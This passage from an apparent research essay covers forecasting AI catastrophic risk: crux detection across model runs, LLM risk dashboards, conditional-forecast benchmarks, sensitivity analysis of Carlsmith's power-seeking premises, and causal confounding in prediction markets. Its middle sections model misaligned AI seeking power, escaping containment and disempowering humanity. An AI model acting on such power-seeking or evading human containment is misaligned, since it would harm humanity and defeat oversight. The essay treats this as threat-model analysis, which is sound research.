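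A second experiment came closer to looking for indicator events. For each of 500 questions, a model proposed three to five subquestions meant to be informative about the main one. Another model researched and forecast the subquestions, and a third used the results in its final forecast. The Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132, and the version with subquestions scored better in 94.4% of simulated samples. But this version also included extra research, most of it done two days later, so the improvement may come from more reading or fresher news. Giving the model the same amount of extra research on arbitrary subquestions would show how much the choice of subquestion matters.

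### Events a model names and points on which it wavers

A model that forecasts the same question several times will give somewhat different answers for different reasons. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) define a crux as a factual question on which these forecasts disagree and whose answer could have changed the conclusion. They tested whether models can name cruxes in advance.

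The researchers used 15 Metaculus questions, with about 30 forecasts of each, and 59 games in a college basketball tournament, with nine forecasts of each. On Metaculus, every run did its own web searches. For basketball, the researchers prepared three scouting reports on each team and gave each run a different pairing of reports, so that differences between forecasts could not come from the searches.

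To find the cruxes, a model compared the nine runs in all 36 possible pairs and listed the factual questions on which they differed. Separately, a model that was given none of the runs predicted where they would disagree. The researchers drew 25 cruxes from each list, pooled them and grouped those that a smaller model judged equivalent. The *overlap* score is the share of groups that contain cruxes from both lists.

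The overlap depends on group size. A crux in a group of its own can never count as shared. If the lists were interchangeable, with 25 cruxes in each, a group of two would have a 51% chance of containing cruxes from both lists, and a group of five would have a 95% chance. The researchers therefore kept the groups fixed, shuffled the labels that recorded which list each crux came from, and calculated the overlap again.

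| Source of the cruxes compared with those from many runs | Basketball: overlap | Basketball: shuffled | Metaculus: overlap | Metaculus: shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named in advance | 13.4% | 39.2% | 39.9% | 70.9% |
| Read from a single run | 18.8% | 25.1% | 48.5% | 44.0% |

The cruxes named in advance overlapped less than shuffled ones in 55 of the 59 games and 13 of the 15 Metaculus events. The shuffled figure is the overlap that two lists from the same source would have, so any consistent difference between the lists lowers the overlap. The named cruxes probably still overlapped more than a list of random questions about basketball would.

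The predicted and actual cruxes differ partly in how specific they are. For a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, the model predicted that the runs would disagree about whether free throws would be decisive, while one actual disagreement was about whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game. When the researchers asked for more specific predictions, the gap between overlap and baseline narrowed from 24.7 points to 16.4, but only because the baseline fell. The overlap stayed at about 17%, so the lists evidently differ in subject as well as in detail.

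Reading one run identifies cruxes better than asking for them in advance, but it can't show which of that run's assumptions another run would contradict. In the basketball games, the cruxes from a single run matched only 28.6% of those found by comparing many. Comparing five of the nine runs found 61% of the distinct cruxes, and comparing seven found 83%, with no sign of leveling off. On Metaculus, the cruxes from a single run did about as well as a random sample of the full list.

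The study has a more basic limit for choosing indicator events, which is that comparing runs finds where a model's reasoning is unstable. This is useful for checking a forecast, but it doesn't measure information gain. Many of the disagreements were about past or present facts, which a forecaster can simply look up. An important future event may also cause no disagreement, as would happen if every run gave the capability finding the same probability and would change its forecast by the same amount in response.

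Reber and colleagues also count every crux equally, so they can't tell whether the missed ones would have moved the forecast much. They used small models, and on Metaculus the predicting model saw none of the web pages that the runs had found. The events that models named in CruxBench moved market prices somewhat more than would be expected from random timing, so a model may suggest useful events even if it is bad at predicting its own reasoning.

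### A weekly forecast of catastrophe

In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute began publishing language models' forecasts of AI risk, including conditional ones. Its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) describes a dashboard that updates weekly. Each model searches the web, reads what it finds and submits probabilities with a short explanation. The published forecast is the median from the four eligible models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with no more than one from each model family.

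The main question is whether AI will cause a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the ensemble's forecasts from September 10 and compares them with the answers the Institute's panel of experts gave to a similar question.

| AI-caused catastrophe by | Models | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
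| 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

The conditional forecasts use a capability threshold as the indicator event. Each model predicts the highest score any AI will have on the Epoch index six months later, then forecasts the risk if progress is faster or slower than that. In September, the median prediction for March 2027 was 176. When each model assumed a score at the 75th percentile of its own range, the ensemble's forecast probability of a catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. That would raise a probability of 0.47% to about 0.67%.

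Information gain also requires a probability for each branch and a forecast for slow progress, which the announcement doesn't give. One simple assumption is that the 75th-percentile score represents every score above the median. Fast and slow progress then have a 50% chance each, and the law of total probability puts the risk with slow progress at 0.27%:

Information gain = 0.0431 − 0.5 × 0.0578 − 0.5 × 0.0272 = 0.0006 bits

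This is 1.4% of the maximum. If the factor of 1.42 applies only to the top quarter of scores, the share falls to 0.4%. On either assumption, we would learn very little from six months of news about capabilities, though a 42% rise in the forecast might sound large.

The factor is also hard to interpret because each model uses its own 75th percentile, which might be a score of 178 for one and 185 for another. With a fixed threshold, all four models would be given the same event, and the Institute could later check which branch had occurred.

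Adding models does not necessarily add independent evidence. Two of the four models at launch came from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, and even models from many developers can give similar answers. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment. The middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, while the middle 90% of AI researchers asked the same question answered between 0% and 70%. The models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of their explanations. Kauk concludes that they are probably repeating an average of what people have written. If so, an ensemble's conditional forecasts may also reproduce published opinions about which events matter.

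In the same study, more expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher risk estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Replacing an old model with a better one could therefore raise a dashboard's published risk even if nothing in the world has changed. Almost half of the variation among single answers came from repeating the same question to the same model, and averaging five runs removed most of this run-to-run variation. Without such averaging, some of the apparent effect of an indicator event could be noise.

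### Whether models can forecast conditionally

The best AI forecasters are now about as good as the best people on ordinary questions. The Forecasting Research Institute announced in July that AI was probably level with skilled human forecasters on its main benchmark (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). In a Metaculus contest, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .935; Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

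This skill may not extend to conditional questions. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the Institute tested models on these questions about a year earlier and found them significantly worse, apparently because the models didn't fully understand the concept. The experts he spoke to thought models were still worse at such questions than top superforecasters, and expected gradual improvement rather than a sudden jump.

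Computer games allow a better test of conditional forecasts than real events do. Researchers can save a game and play on from the same point a thousand times, whereas only one branch of a real event ever occurs.

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) tested language models' conditional forecasts in Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilizations compete for territory. The researchers let the computer play eight games to turn 60, then continued each one from that point 1,000 times, to turn 210. They gave 24 language models a description of the game at turn 60 and asked them to forecast later events. They then revealed one fact about turns 61 to 90, such as the outbreak of a war, and asked again. Among the replays in which that fact was true, the share in which the later event also occurred gave the true conditional probability, to within sampling error.

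The models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time when the new fact should have changed the forecast by more than five percentage points. But they often moved by the wrong amount, and on average their forecasts were no more accurate after the new fact than before. Their average squared error was 0.119, equivalent to missing by about 34 percentage points. No model did better than a baseline that used only the frequency of similar events in other games, which had an average squared error of 0.064.

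The size of the change strongly affects how events rank. For the capability finding in the earlier example, halving both changes would cut the information gain from 0.031 bits to 0.007. A model that underestimates some changes and overestimates others can therefore rank events in the wrong order even if it gets the direction of every change right.

The models' ordinary forecasts of Freeciv were poor too, so this result doesn't show that they are specifically bad at conditional reasoning. Someone who knew the true probability of each event but ignored the new fact would have scored 0.015, so most of the error was probably there before the researchers revealed that fact. Comparing the predicted change in probability with the true change would isolate conditional reasoning better. The researchers also ran the models at the lowest reasoning setting wherever they could control it, and gave them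 a text summary without a map.

Language models did better when the condition was an intervention with well-understood effects. Lee and colleagues simulated an epidemic among 5,000 people and asked models how many would become infected if 25%, 50% or 90% were vaccinated. All 23 models with complete answers beat a baseline that ignored the vaccine. Models can learn from textbooks how vaccines slow an epidemic, but no comparable body of evidence exists on how a computing limit would affect the risk from AI.

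Language models overestimated the probability of rare events even in forecasts without conditions. In a city-building game, their average forecasts for events with an average probability of 1.5% ranged from 5% to 30%, depending on the model, although more capable models overestimated less. A similar bias in forecasts about AI could rank rare events such as the major incident too high.

Games are simpler than the world, but at least one error appeared in both. Models set the upper end of their ranges too low in Freeciv and when forecasting historical measles outbreaks in the United States. Conditional questions about real events would still be a more direct test, and Bosse and colleagues suggest extending their system to write them. Researchers could generate thousands of pairs of events due within weeks, ask for the probability of one event given each outcome of the other, and score the forecast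 whose condition was met.

For an outcome in 2100, researchers could at least use the follow-up proposed for the interview study's participants. After an indicator event occurs, they would get a new forecast from the model and compare it with the conditional forecast it gave earlier. Other news would also affect the new forecast, so the test would need many events. The test couldn't show that the model's forecast for 2100 was right, but a model that fails to predict its own updates would be a poor guide to which events should change people's forecasts.

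## Sensitivity analysis in models of the path to the outcome

The methods described so far need new forecasts or a new market price for every event. An alternative is to build one model of the whole path to the outcome, put a probability on each step, and change those probabilities to see how far the final probability moves. Engineers call this *sensitivity analysis*. Once the model exists, ranking its steps takes only arithmetic, and the results can't contradict one another as people's separate forecasts often do. But the ranking covers only the steps in the model.

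### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known model of this kind for AI comes from Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as research or strategy, make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people. The outcome is that such systems seek power in ways nobody intended and cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Carlsmith divides the path into six premises and gives each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. Multiplying them gives

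0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 5.1%

There are several ways to measure how much each premise matters. A *one-at-a-time swing* is the change in P(U) when one input moves from a low value to a high one and the others stay fixed. *Birnbaum importance*, which comes from reliability engineering, compares the model's result when a step is certain with its result when the step is impossible:

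Birnbaum importance = P(U if the step happens) − P(U if it does not)

When P(U) is simply the product of the steps' probabilities, it is zero if any step fails, so a step's importance is P(U) divided by that step's probability. If P(U) is 5.1%, a step with a probability of 40% has an importance of 5.1% / 0.40, or 12.8 percentage points.

A *variance-based index* takes into account the modeler's uncertainty about the inputs. It is the share of the variance in P(U) that would disappear, on average, if the modeler learned the right value for one input. In a product of independent inputs, the variance due to one input alone is the product of its Birnbaum importance and its standard deviation, squared. The standard deviations in the table are invented, and each swing runs from one standard deviation below Carlsmith's figure to one above.

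| Premise | Probability | Birnbaum importance (points) | Standard deviation (points) | Swing (points) | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 7.9 | 10 | 1.6 | 6% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 6.4 | 10 | 1.3 | 4% |
| 3. Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive | 40% | **12.8** | 20 | **5.1** | **60%** |
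| 4. Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 7.9 | 10 | 1.6 | 6% |
| 5. This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | **12.8** | 10 | 2.6 | 15% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.4 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.2% |

Birnbaum importance is highest for the two least likely premises, that alignment is difficult and that the damage spreads to all of humanity. They tie because they are equally likely. The variance-based index ranks alignment higher because the example assumes twice as much uncertainty about it. The individual shares of the variance add up to 91%. The remaining 9% comes from the effects of changing inputs together, which changing one input at a time can't reveal.

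The Birnbaum ranking shows only which premise would raise the risk most if it became certain. It doesn't help in choosing which step to prevent, because halving any premise's probability halves the risk, and making any premise impossible removes all 5.1 points. Like relative risk, the ranking also ignores how likely a premise is to become certain, so it puts the major incident from the earlier example (71 points) far ahead of the capability finding (12). Multiplying the squared importance by P(C) × P(not C) gives the expected squared change, which accounts for the event's probability.

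Carlsmith also tried low and high values for all the premises together, which gave results from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022, he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, could find no published explanation of which premises had changed. Based on the table, raising premise 3 or premise 5 alone could have brought the product above 10%, but raising any other single premise to 100% would bring it to at most 7.9%.

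The premises look much more informative than the events in the expert surveys. If learning whether premise 3 holds left the other probabilities unchanged, it would resolve 24% of the uncertainty about U, compared with 14.7% for the experts' best event in the interview study. But this high score follows from the assumption that no catastrophe can happen without premise 3. Carlsmith also warns that the premises are too imprecise for proper forecasting. Forecasters would have to operationalize them before watching for them as indicator events.

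### Fault trees and networks

Unlike a chain, a *fault tree* can have several routes to the outcome. The modeler starts from the failure and works backward, joining events with AND gates, where all of them must happen, and OR gates, where one is enough. For two independent events with probabilities a and b, an AND gate gives a probability of a × b and an OR gate gives 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). The importance of the first event is b with an AND gate and 1 − b with an OR gate. An event therefore matters more when the other events required with it are likely, and less when an alternative to it is likely.

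*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe for Risk and Decision Analysis* (2016) applies fault trees to AI systems that become far more intelligent than humans by improving their own hardware or software. It combines them with influence diagrams, which add the decisions people could make to prevent a catastrophe. The model shows which combinations of events would be enough to cause one, but ranking the events would also require probabilities.

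The *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) maps the main hypotheses and disagreements about catastrophic AI risk, based on published arguments and conversations with experts. It builds on an earlier diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah. The first version of the project's software could take probabilities, but the researchers planned to collect most of the experts' estimates later. The map therefore shows how the disagreements are connected, but not which of them matter most.

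A *Bayesian network* can represent these connections numerically. Arrows run from each event to the events it influences, and each event has a table giving its probability for every combination of outcomes of the events that point to it. The conditional trees built from expert interviews are a simple version. In a full network, one event can influence several others, so it may affect the outcome by more than one route.

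The essay *ai x risk integrating on the shoulders of giants* uses a toy example to argue that missing connections distort estimates. It first assumes a 30% chance that AGI is feasible and an 80% chance that people build it if it is, which gives a 24% chance that AGI is built. It then adds a 60% chance of strong incentives. If AGI is feasible, people have a 90% chance of building it with strong incentives and a 5% chance without them, so the overall chance falls to 17%. The essay describes the first figure as an overestimate caused by leaving incentives out. But the new numbers imply a 56% chance that people build AGI if it is feasible, which contradicts the original 80%, and either number could be wrong.

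The essay's full network gives misaligned AGI a 1.68% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2070, or 5.32% if someone builds AGI by then. The calculation draws 10,000 sets of inputs for each point in time to reflect uncertainty about them. The essay leaves sensitivity analysis for later, but its inputs allow a partial ranking. In the model, misaligned goals require a workable AGI design, which has a 65% chance of existing by 2070. There is a 40% chance that the people deploying the AI misunderstand the system they are putting it into. Given a workable design, the chance of misaligned goals is 80% if they misunderstand that system and 60% otherwise. A workable design therefore has an importance of 68 points for misaligned goals, and misunderstanding has 13. Their ranking for catastrophe could differ, because the design also influences other parts of the network.

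More recent work models narrower harms in greater detail. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes a method that breaks attack scenarios into steps, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of hackers' techniques. The modelers use case studies, intelligence on past attacks and expert review to estimate the risk when attackers use little or no AI, and represent it as a Bayesian network. They then choose indicators, such as benchmark scores, and estimate how much a given score would change each part of the network. Finally, a Monte Carlo simulation draws many sets of inputs at random to produce a range of possible risks.

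This design connects an observable event, such as a model reaching some benchmark score, to the final harm through explicit steps. It also shows why the same gain in ability can have different effects. If AI raises an attacker's chance of completing one step from 20% to 40%, the number of successful attacks doubles. If it raises the chance of completing another step from 80% to 100%, that number increases by only a quarter.

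The inputs still depend heavily on judgment. One expert reviews each baseline model. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns that experts may overestimate the likelihood of a recent, widely reported failure relative to more common but less prominent ones. A simulation using those estimates would carry the error into its ranking.

### "Dissolving" AI risk

Bates used a simulation to argue that AI is probably less dangerous than most people who study the subject think. He surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert. They gave probabilities for the steps in a version of Carlsmith's path. This version starts once someone has invented AGI, and it separates AI that escapes control from AI that people deliberately use to cause a catastrophe. Multiplying the average answers gives an 18.7% risk from out-of-control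 AI.

Bates then ran 5,000 simulations, each of which picked a random respondent's answer for every step and multiplied the answers together. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord had used this method in 2018 on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has seen the alien civilizations that simple estimates predict. One low answer makes the product small, and high answers for other steps can't compensate because no probability exceeds 100%. For example, four answers of 60% and one of 10% give a product of 1.3%.

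Bates found that just over half of the simulations gave a risk below 3%, while about 5% gave a risk of 50% or more. His headline estimate was 1.6%, the geometric mean of the simulated odds.

That number depends on the choice of average. When the draws are independent, the simple average of the products equals the product of the simple averages, so uncertainty about the steps spreads out the results but can't lower their simple average. Bates himself puts that average at perhaps 15%.

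Readers of the essay objected that the simple average is the right one for betting or planning. If the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 49%, the chance of catastrophe is 25%, but the geometric mean of the odds implies only 9%. The geometric mean can be a reasonable way to combine different people's forecasts of the same event. In that case, though, the simulated results describe disagreement among respondents, and the share of results below 3% isn't the probability that the world is safe.

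Another problem is that the simulations mix answers from different people. Suppose half the respondents give 90% for each of five steps and the other half give 10%. Multiplying each person's own answers gives risks of 59% and 0.001%, which average about 30%. Drawing the answer for each step separately gives an average of 3%. People who expect alignment to fail may well also expect containment to fail, so separate draws could seriously understate the risk. Bates acknowledges that the method is "incredibly brittle" when inputs are correlated. Risk modelers can represent these correlations with functions called copulas or, more simply, draw each respondent's answers as a set.

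Bates also looked for the steps that best distinguish simulations with a risk below 3% from those above 35%. He compared graphs of the inputs by eye and concluded that the most useful step to learn about was containment, meaning whether people could stop a misbehaving AI before it disempowered humanity. Elsewhere in the essay, he calls the difficulty of alignment the best early way to tell low-risk worlds from high-risk ones. A variance-based index would have given each step a number and made the two claims easier to check.

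The survey provides some separate evidence that containment matters. The self-described experts' answers multiply to 29.6%, compared with 18.7% for all respondents. Bates attributes almost all of this difference to containment, where the experts gave AI a 75.9% chance of disempowering humanity, compared with 57.0% in the full sample. But on a log scale, where the steps' contributions add up to the total difference, containment accounts for about 62%, and the chance that nobody deliberately gives the AI a catastrophic task accounts for another 23%.

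### How the structure decides the ranking

A modeler can change which step ranks as most important by grouping the steps differently, without changing any belief about the world. Carlsmith's appendix restates the argument with three premises: the systems become feasible (65%), alignment is much harder than building attractive but misaligned systems (35%), and deployed systems cause an existential catastrophe (20%). The product is still about 5%, but the last premise now has a Birnbaum importance of 23 points, compared with 13 for alignment, because it combines three steps from the longer version.

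Splitting a step, by contrast, makes it look less important. If the 40% premise about alignment became two steps of 63% each, each would have an importance of about 8 points, and neither would stand out from the premises at 65%. Analysts should compare steps that are similarly broad, or group related steps and rank the groups.

The number of steps can also affect the overall estimate. Carlsmith notes that people may be reluctant to give any step a very high probability, so adding steps tends to lower the result. If someone never gives a step more than 90%, their overall estimate can't exceed about 53% with six steps, or about 12% with 20. But using very few steps can hide how many things have to happen. Carlsmith adds that people may struggle to fully imagine that the earlier steps have happened, and may therefore set the later probabilities too low.

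*Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) faces the same objection and addresses whether its framework is "a trick". As a check, it applies the framework to 2100 and gets about 41%. This shows that multiplying many factors doesn't always produce a tiny number, but not that every factor is necessary. The comparison also shows that a step's importance depends on the deadline. A war that delays AI for decades could prevent AGI by 2043 while hardly affecting its chances by 2100.

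Bates tested for this problem by merging some of the steps, leaving four. Very low results became less common, but the geometric mean barely changed. However, the merged model is still a single chain, so the test doesn't cover the possibility of catastrophe by another route.

A model gives zero weight to any route to the outcome that it omits. Carlsmith describes the product of his six premises' probabilities as a lower bound, since power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe without all six being true. For example, companies might build such systems out of scientific curiosity despite weak incentives. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. He also leaves out catastrophes in which AI gives the wrong people too much power.

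Adding a route to catastrophe can change the ranking of the premises as well as the total risk. Suppose human misuse of these systems has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe once they become feasible, independently of the other premises. The total risk rises from 5.1% to 11.1%. Feasibility now has an importance of 17.1 points and alignment 11.6, because both routes require the systems to exist but only one requires alignment to be hard.

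Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, object to using one multiplication for every path to catastrophe. They distinguish misaligned AI, harmful use by people, organizational failures and competition to deploy AI, and argue that different safeguards matter for each. Blocking a step that one path requires reduces the risk from that path, but analysts must check the other paths before concluding that the overall risk has fallen. They decline to estimate the probability of extinction.

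The results also depend on which outcome the model breaks into steps. Someone who regards catastrophe as the default could list six things that must all go right for humanity to avoid it. If those six things had Carlsmith's six probabilities, humanity would have a 5% chance of avoiding catastrophe. The least likely steps would still rank first, but they would now be safeguards rather than steps toward catastrophe.

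Automation makes it easier to compare different structures. *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (Meyer, 2025) describes *AMTAIR*, a system in which language models turn written arguments into Bayesian networks. The models first identify the events and the arrows between them, then extract or estimate the probabilities. The network for Carlsmith's report had 23 events and 29 arrows instead of six premises in a line. Different runs on the same text may produce somewhat different networks. The system also fills in missing probabilities with the least informative values, which for a yes-or-no event with no other evidence means 50%, so a ranking of the steps could depend on numbers that Carlsmith never gave. Running the extraction several times and ranking the steps in each network would show which results hold across the different networks.

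### Conditional forecasts as inputs

*The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* proposes building these models from conditional forecasts. An expert forecasts U with and without an event, then forecasts that event with and without the developments that bear on it, and continues until the network represents the expert's main reasons. Information gain measures the importance of each event.

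The proposal allows each person to have a different network, whereas the 2023 adversarial collaboration gave everyone the same questions. One person may see several events as signs of institutional competence, so learning about one tells them most of what they could learn from the others. Someone else may see the same events as unrelated. The essay suggests that people forecast on each other's networks, which would help show whether they disagree about an event's probability, its effect on U, or whether it belongs in the model.

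The authors tried part of this at a forecasting conference in 2023. Half the participants proposed events relevant to hard questions, such as what share of the world's married couples will be same-sex in 2050, and the other half scored them. On average, events from a version of GPT-3.5 trained for the task scored higher than those from people. The judges didn't know which events came from the model, but the authors stress that the test was very small.

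The scoring method has a flaw that could affect such comparisons. It doesn't require a person's forecasts to be consistent, because its authors regard a change of mind as a sign that an event was informative. Suppose someone starts at 10% for U, thinks about an event, and then gives U a 13% chance whether or not the event happens. Learning whether it happens would tell them nothing about U, but the formula gives the event a share of 1.4%, more than many events received in the expert surveys. Starting from the 13% implied by the conditional forecasts would correctly reduce the score to zero.

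## Observed association and causal effect

A forecast conditional on a strict AI law passing reflects both the law's effects and the conditions that persuaded lawmakers to pass it. A legislature deciding whether to pass the law needs to know only what the law would change, because passing it can't alter the conditions that made it seem necessary. Statisticians write the usual conditional forecast as P(U|C), the probability of U given that C is observed, and use P(U|do(C)) for the probability of U if someone brings C about whatever the circumstances. The *causal effect* of C is P(U|do(C)) − P(U|do(not C)).

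The two probabilities can differ when a third factor, called a *confounder*, influences both C and U. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025), the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight gives a medical example. People with high levels of vitamin D are about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels. But those with high levels are also thinner, richer and less likely to smoke. Randomized trials suggest that taking vitamin D reduces the risk of death only a little, if at all.

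### A law that works but looks dangerous

Suppose advanced AI is either very dangerous or only slightly dangerous, and forecasters don't know which. Lawmakers see some signs of how dangerous it is, so they are more likely to pass a strict law if the danger is high. The law halves the risk of catastrophe in either case.

| | Danger is high | Danger is low |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 30% | 70% |
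| Chance that the law passes | 80% | 20% |
| Risk of catastrophe without the law | 20% | 2% |
| Risk of catastrophe with the law | 10% | 1% |

There is a 24% chance (0.30 × 0.80) that the danger is high and the law passes, and a 14% chance (0.70 × 0.20) that the danger is low and the law passes anyway. If the law passes, the probability of high danger is therefore 24/38, or 63.2%. If it doesn't, the probability is 6/62, or 9.7%. Forecasters who know all this should give these conditional forecasts:

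P(U|law) = 0.632 × 10% + 0.368 × 1% = 6.7%

P(U|no law) = 0.097 × 20% + 0.903 × 2% = 3.7%

To find the effect of imposing the law, we keep the original 30% chance of high danger, because imposing a law doesn't change how dangerous AI was to begin with:

P(U|do(law)) = 0.30 × 10% + 0.70 × 1% = 3.7%

P(U|do(no law)) = 0.30 × 20% + 0.70 × 2% = 7.4%

Imposing the law cuts the risk from 7.4% to 3.7%, yet forecasters rightly become more worried when they hear that it has passed. (That 3.7% appears in both pairs is a coincidence.)

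Judged by information gain, this law would look like minor bad news. The overall forecast is 4.9%, and learning whether the law passes would resolve 1.1% of the uncertainty. If the law had no effect, the forecast after its passage would be 13.4%, and learning whether it passes would resolve 5.8% of the uncertainty. If the law cut the risk by 72%, the forecast would be 3.7% whether or not it passed, so learning the answer would resolve none. Information gain would therefore rank the law with no effect first of the three and the most effective law last.

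The distortion is smaller when lawmakers are worse at detecting danger. If they passed the law 60% of the time when danger was high and 40% when it was low, the forecast risk would be 4.5% with the law and 6.0% without it. The law would correctly appear to reduce the risk, but by a quarter instead of a half.

Forecasters could avoid the problem by making separate forecasts for each level of danger and averaging them with the original 30% and 70% weights. In a Bayesian network whose arrows represent causes, deleting the arrow from danger to the law gives the same result. Either way, they have to identify everything that influences both the law's chances and the risk, and avoid holding fixed anything that the law changes. For example, forecasts that assumed a given amount of computing power would leave out the main benefit of a law that limits it.

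### Warning incidents and the conditional trees

The same numbers could apply to a warning incident. Suppose a frightening accident is more likely if AI is very dangerous, and the precautions people take afterwards halve the risk of catastrophe. Forecasters should be more worried after the accident, even though the precautions have made the world safer. If companies concealed every such accident, nobody would take the precautions and the risk would average 7.4%, but forecasters who didn't know about the concealment would put it at 3.7%.

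Accidents do harm of their own, so this is not a reason to welcome them. Companies could also prevent them by building safer systems, which would reduce the underlying danger. The effect of preventing an incident therefore depends on the method, and no single conditional forecast can cover every method.

This affects how policymakers should use the conditional trees, whose links didn't have to be causal. McCaslin and colleagues argue that an event's relevance to policy depends on how strongly it is related to the outcome and how likely people are to observe it. But the superforecasters may have given a limit on computing power a low score because they expected its benefits to offset the bad news that led to it. The researchers do envisage a separate stage of "risk mitigation forecasts", in which experts and forecasters predict which policies would reduce the risk most and what they would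 cost.

Forecasts about capabilities raise a similar problem. The Forecasting Research Institute describes the conditional forecasts on its AIRO dashboard as a way to study how capabilities and policy interventions "shape catastrophic risk". But if AI progress is slower than expected over six months, researchers may have hit an obstacle that will last for years. A government that imposed the same slowdown would have no reason to expect its effect to last that long.

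### Betting on policies

Supporters of prediction markets have argued about this problem for years because some of them want to use conditional bets to choose policies. Gaia Dempsey of Metaculus said in FAS's *Prepping for the CLIMATE TIPPING POINTS TOURNAMENT with Metaculus’ Gaia Dempsey* that its conditional forecasting would make the relative value of different policies "unmistakably clear".

The economist Robin Hanson proposed such markets in 1999. In one of his examples, traders bet on a company's future share price in two markets. The first refunds all bets unless the board dismisses the chief executive, and the second refunds them unless the chief executive stays. A higher predicted price in the first market is a reason to dismiss the chief executive. Hanson later called the application of this idea to government *futarchy*. As *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*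 explains, citizens would vote on what outcomes they want, and the government would adopt whichever policies market prices indicated were most likely to achieve them.

The objection is that these markets estimate P(U|C), not P(U|do(C)). *Prediction market does not imply causation* (Dynomight, 2022) discusses a play-money market on whether anyone would launch a nuclear weapon in combat that year. Its prices implied an 18% chance if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine and 5.4% if it didn't. A no-fly zone could cause clashes with Russian aircraft. Declaring one might also reveal that NATO's leaders were unusually aggressive and likely to take other risks, and the prices don't show how much of the difference comes from each.

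*Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 forum post, suggested that a government could solve this by committing in advance to follow the market. Dynomight shows with two coins that such a commitment isn't enough. Coin A has a 60% chance of landing heads. Coin B always lands the same way, with a 59% chance that it's always heads and a 41% chance that it's always tails. Traders bid on contracts for both coins, the organizer flips whichever coin has the higher price, and holders of that coin's contract get $1 if it lands heads. Everyone who bet on the other coin gets a refund.

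Coin A is the better choice. But if the truth about coin B will come out before the market closes, a contract on B is worth almost $1. If B always lands heads, its price will rise and the contract will pay $1. If it always lands tails, its price will fall and the buyer will get a refund. When a Manifold user ran this market, traders bid coin B up to about 90%. Dynomight also proves that no payout rule can fix this if bets are refunded whenever the price ends too low, because traders' beliefs about what would have happened in those cases never affect their winnings.

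In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* (2025), Hanson replies that the bias arises only when traders set a price, new information appears, and someone then uses that information to decide. Officials could avoid it by announcing the decision just before they make it and letting people with inside knowledge trade. If they aren't sure when they will decide, they could hold a new market before each possible date and include waiting as an option.

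This answer works well for decisions made soon, such as at a board meeting next Tuesday. In the law example, if lawmakers knew no more about the danger than forecasters did, passing the law would reveal nothing, and the conditional forecasts would be 3.7% with it and 7.4% without it. But the forecasting studies cover laws that might pass years or decades after the forecast. People will learn much about AI in the meantime, and lawmakers will respond to it, so Hanson's problematic sequence is almost unavoidable.

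Randomizing some decisions would work in principle. Dynomight suggests rolling a 20-sided die. On 19 of the results, everyone gets a refund and the government decides however it likes. On the remaining one, a coin flip decides the policy and the bets stand. Since the coin flip is unrelated to how dangerous AI is, the prices would reflect the policy's causal effect.

In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson proposes a more limited version, randomly rejecting about 5% of the proposals that would otherwise have been accepted. He says this should give good estimates of what happens without a proposal. A reader asked whether the market would need to cover the random rejections separately, and the law example suggests that it would. If chance blocked 5% of the laws about to pass, P(U|no law) would rise only from 3.7% to 4.0%, because most futures without a law would still be ones where lawmakers had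 seen little danger. A separate market on randomly blocked laws would settle at 13.4%, compared with 6.7% for laws that passed, correctly showing that the law halves the risk.

Few governments would decide at random whether to regulate AI, and Dynomight hopes that NATO won't randomize its decision about no-fly zones. Dynomight still wants more conditional markets, but thinks people should treat their prices like observational statistics, as one piece of evidence to consider skeptically.

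### Forecasts about AI safeguards

The alternative is to ask people directly what a policy would do if it took effect immediately. No event can settle such a question, so Karger and colleagues propose *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards teams of accurate forecasters for predicting the median answer of another such team. This gives forecasters a reason to think carefully, although both teams could make the same mistake.

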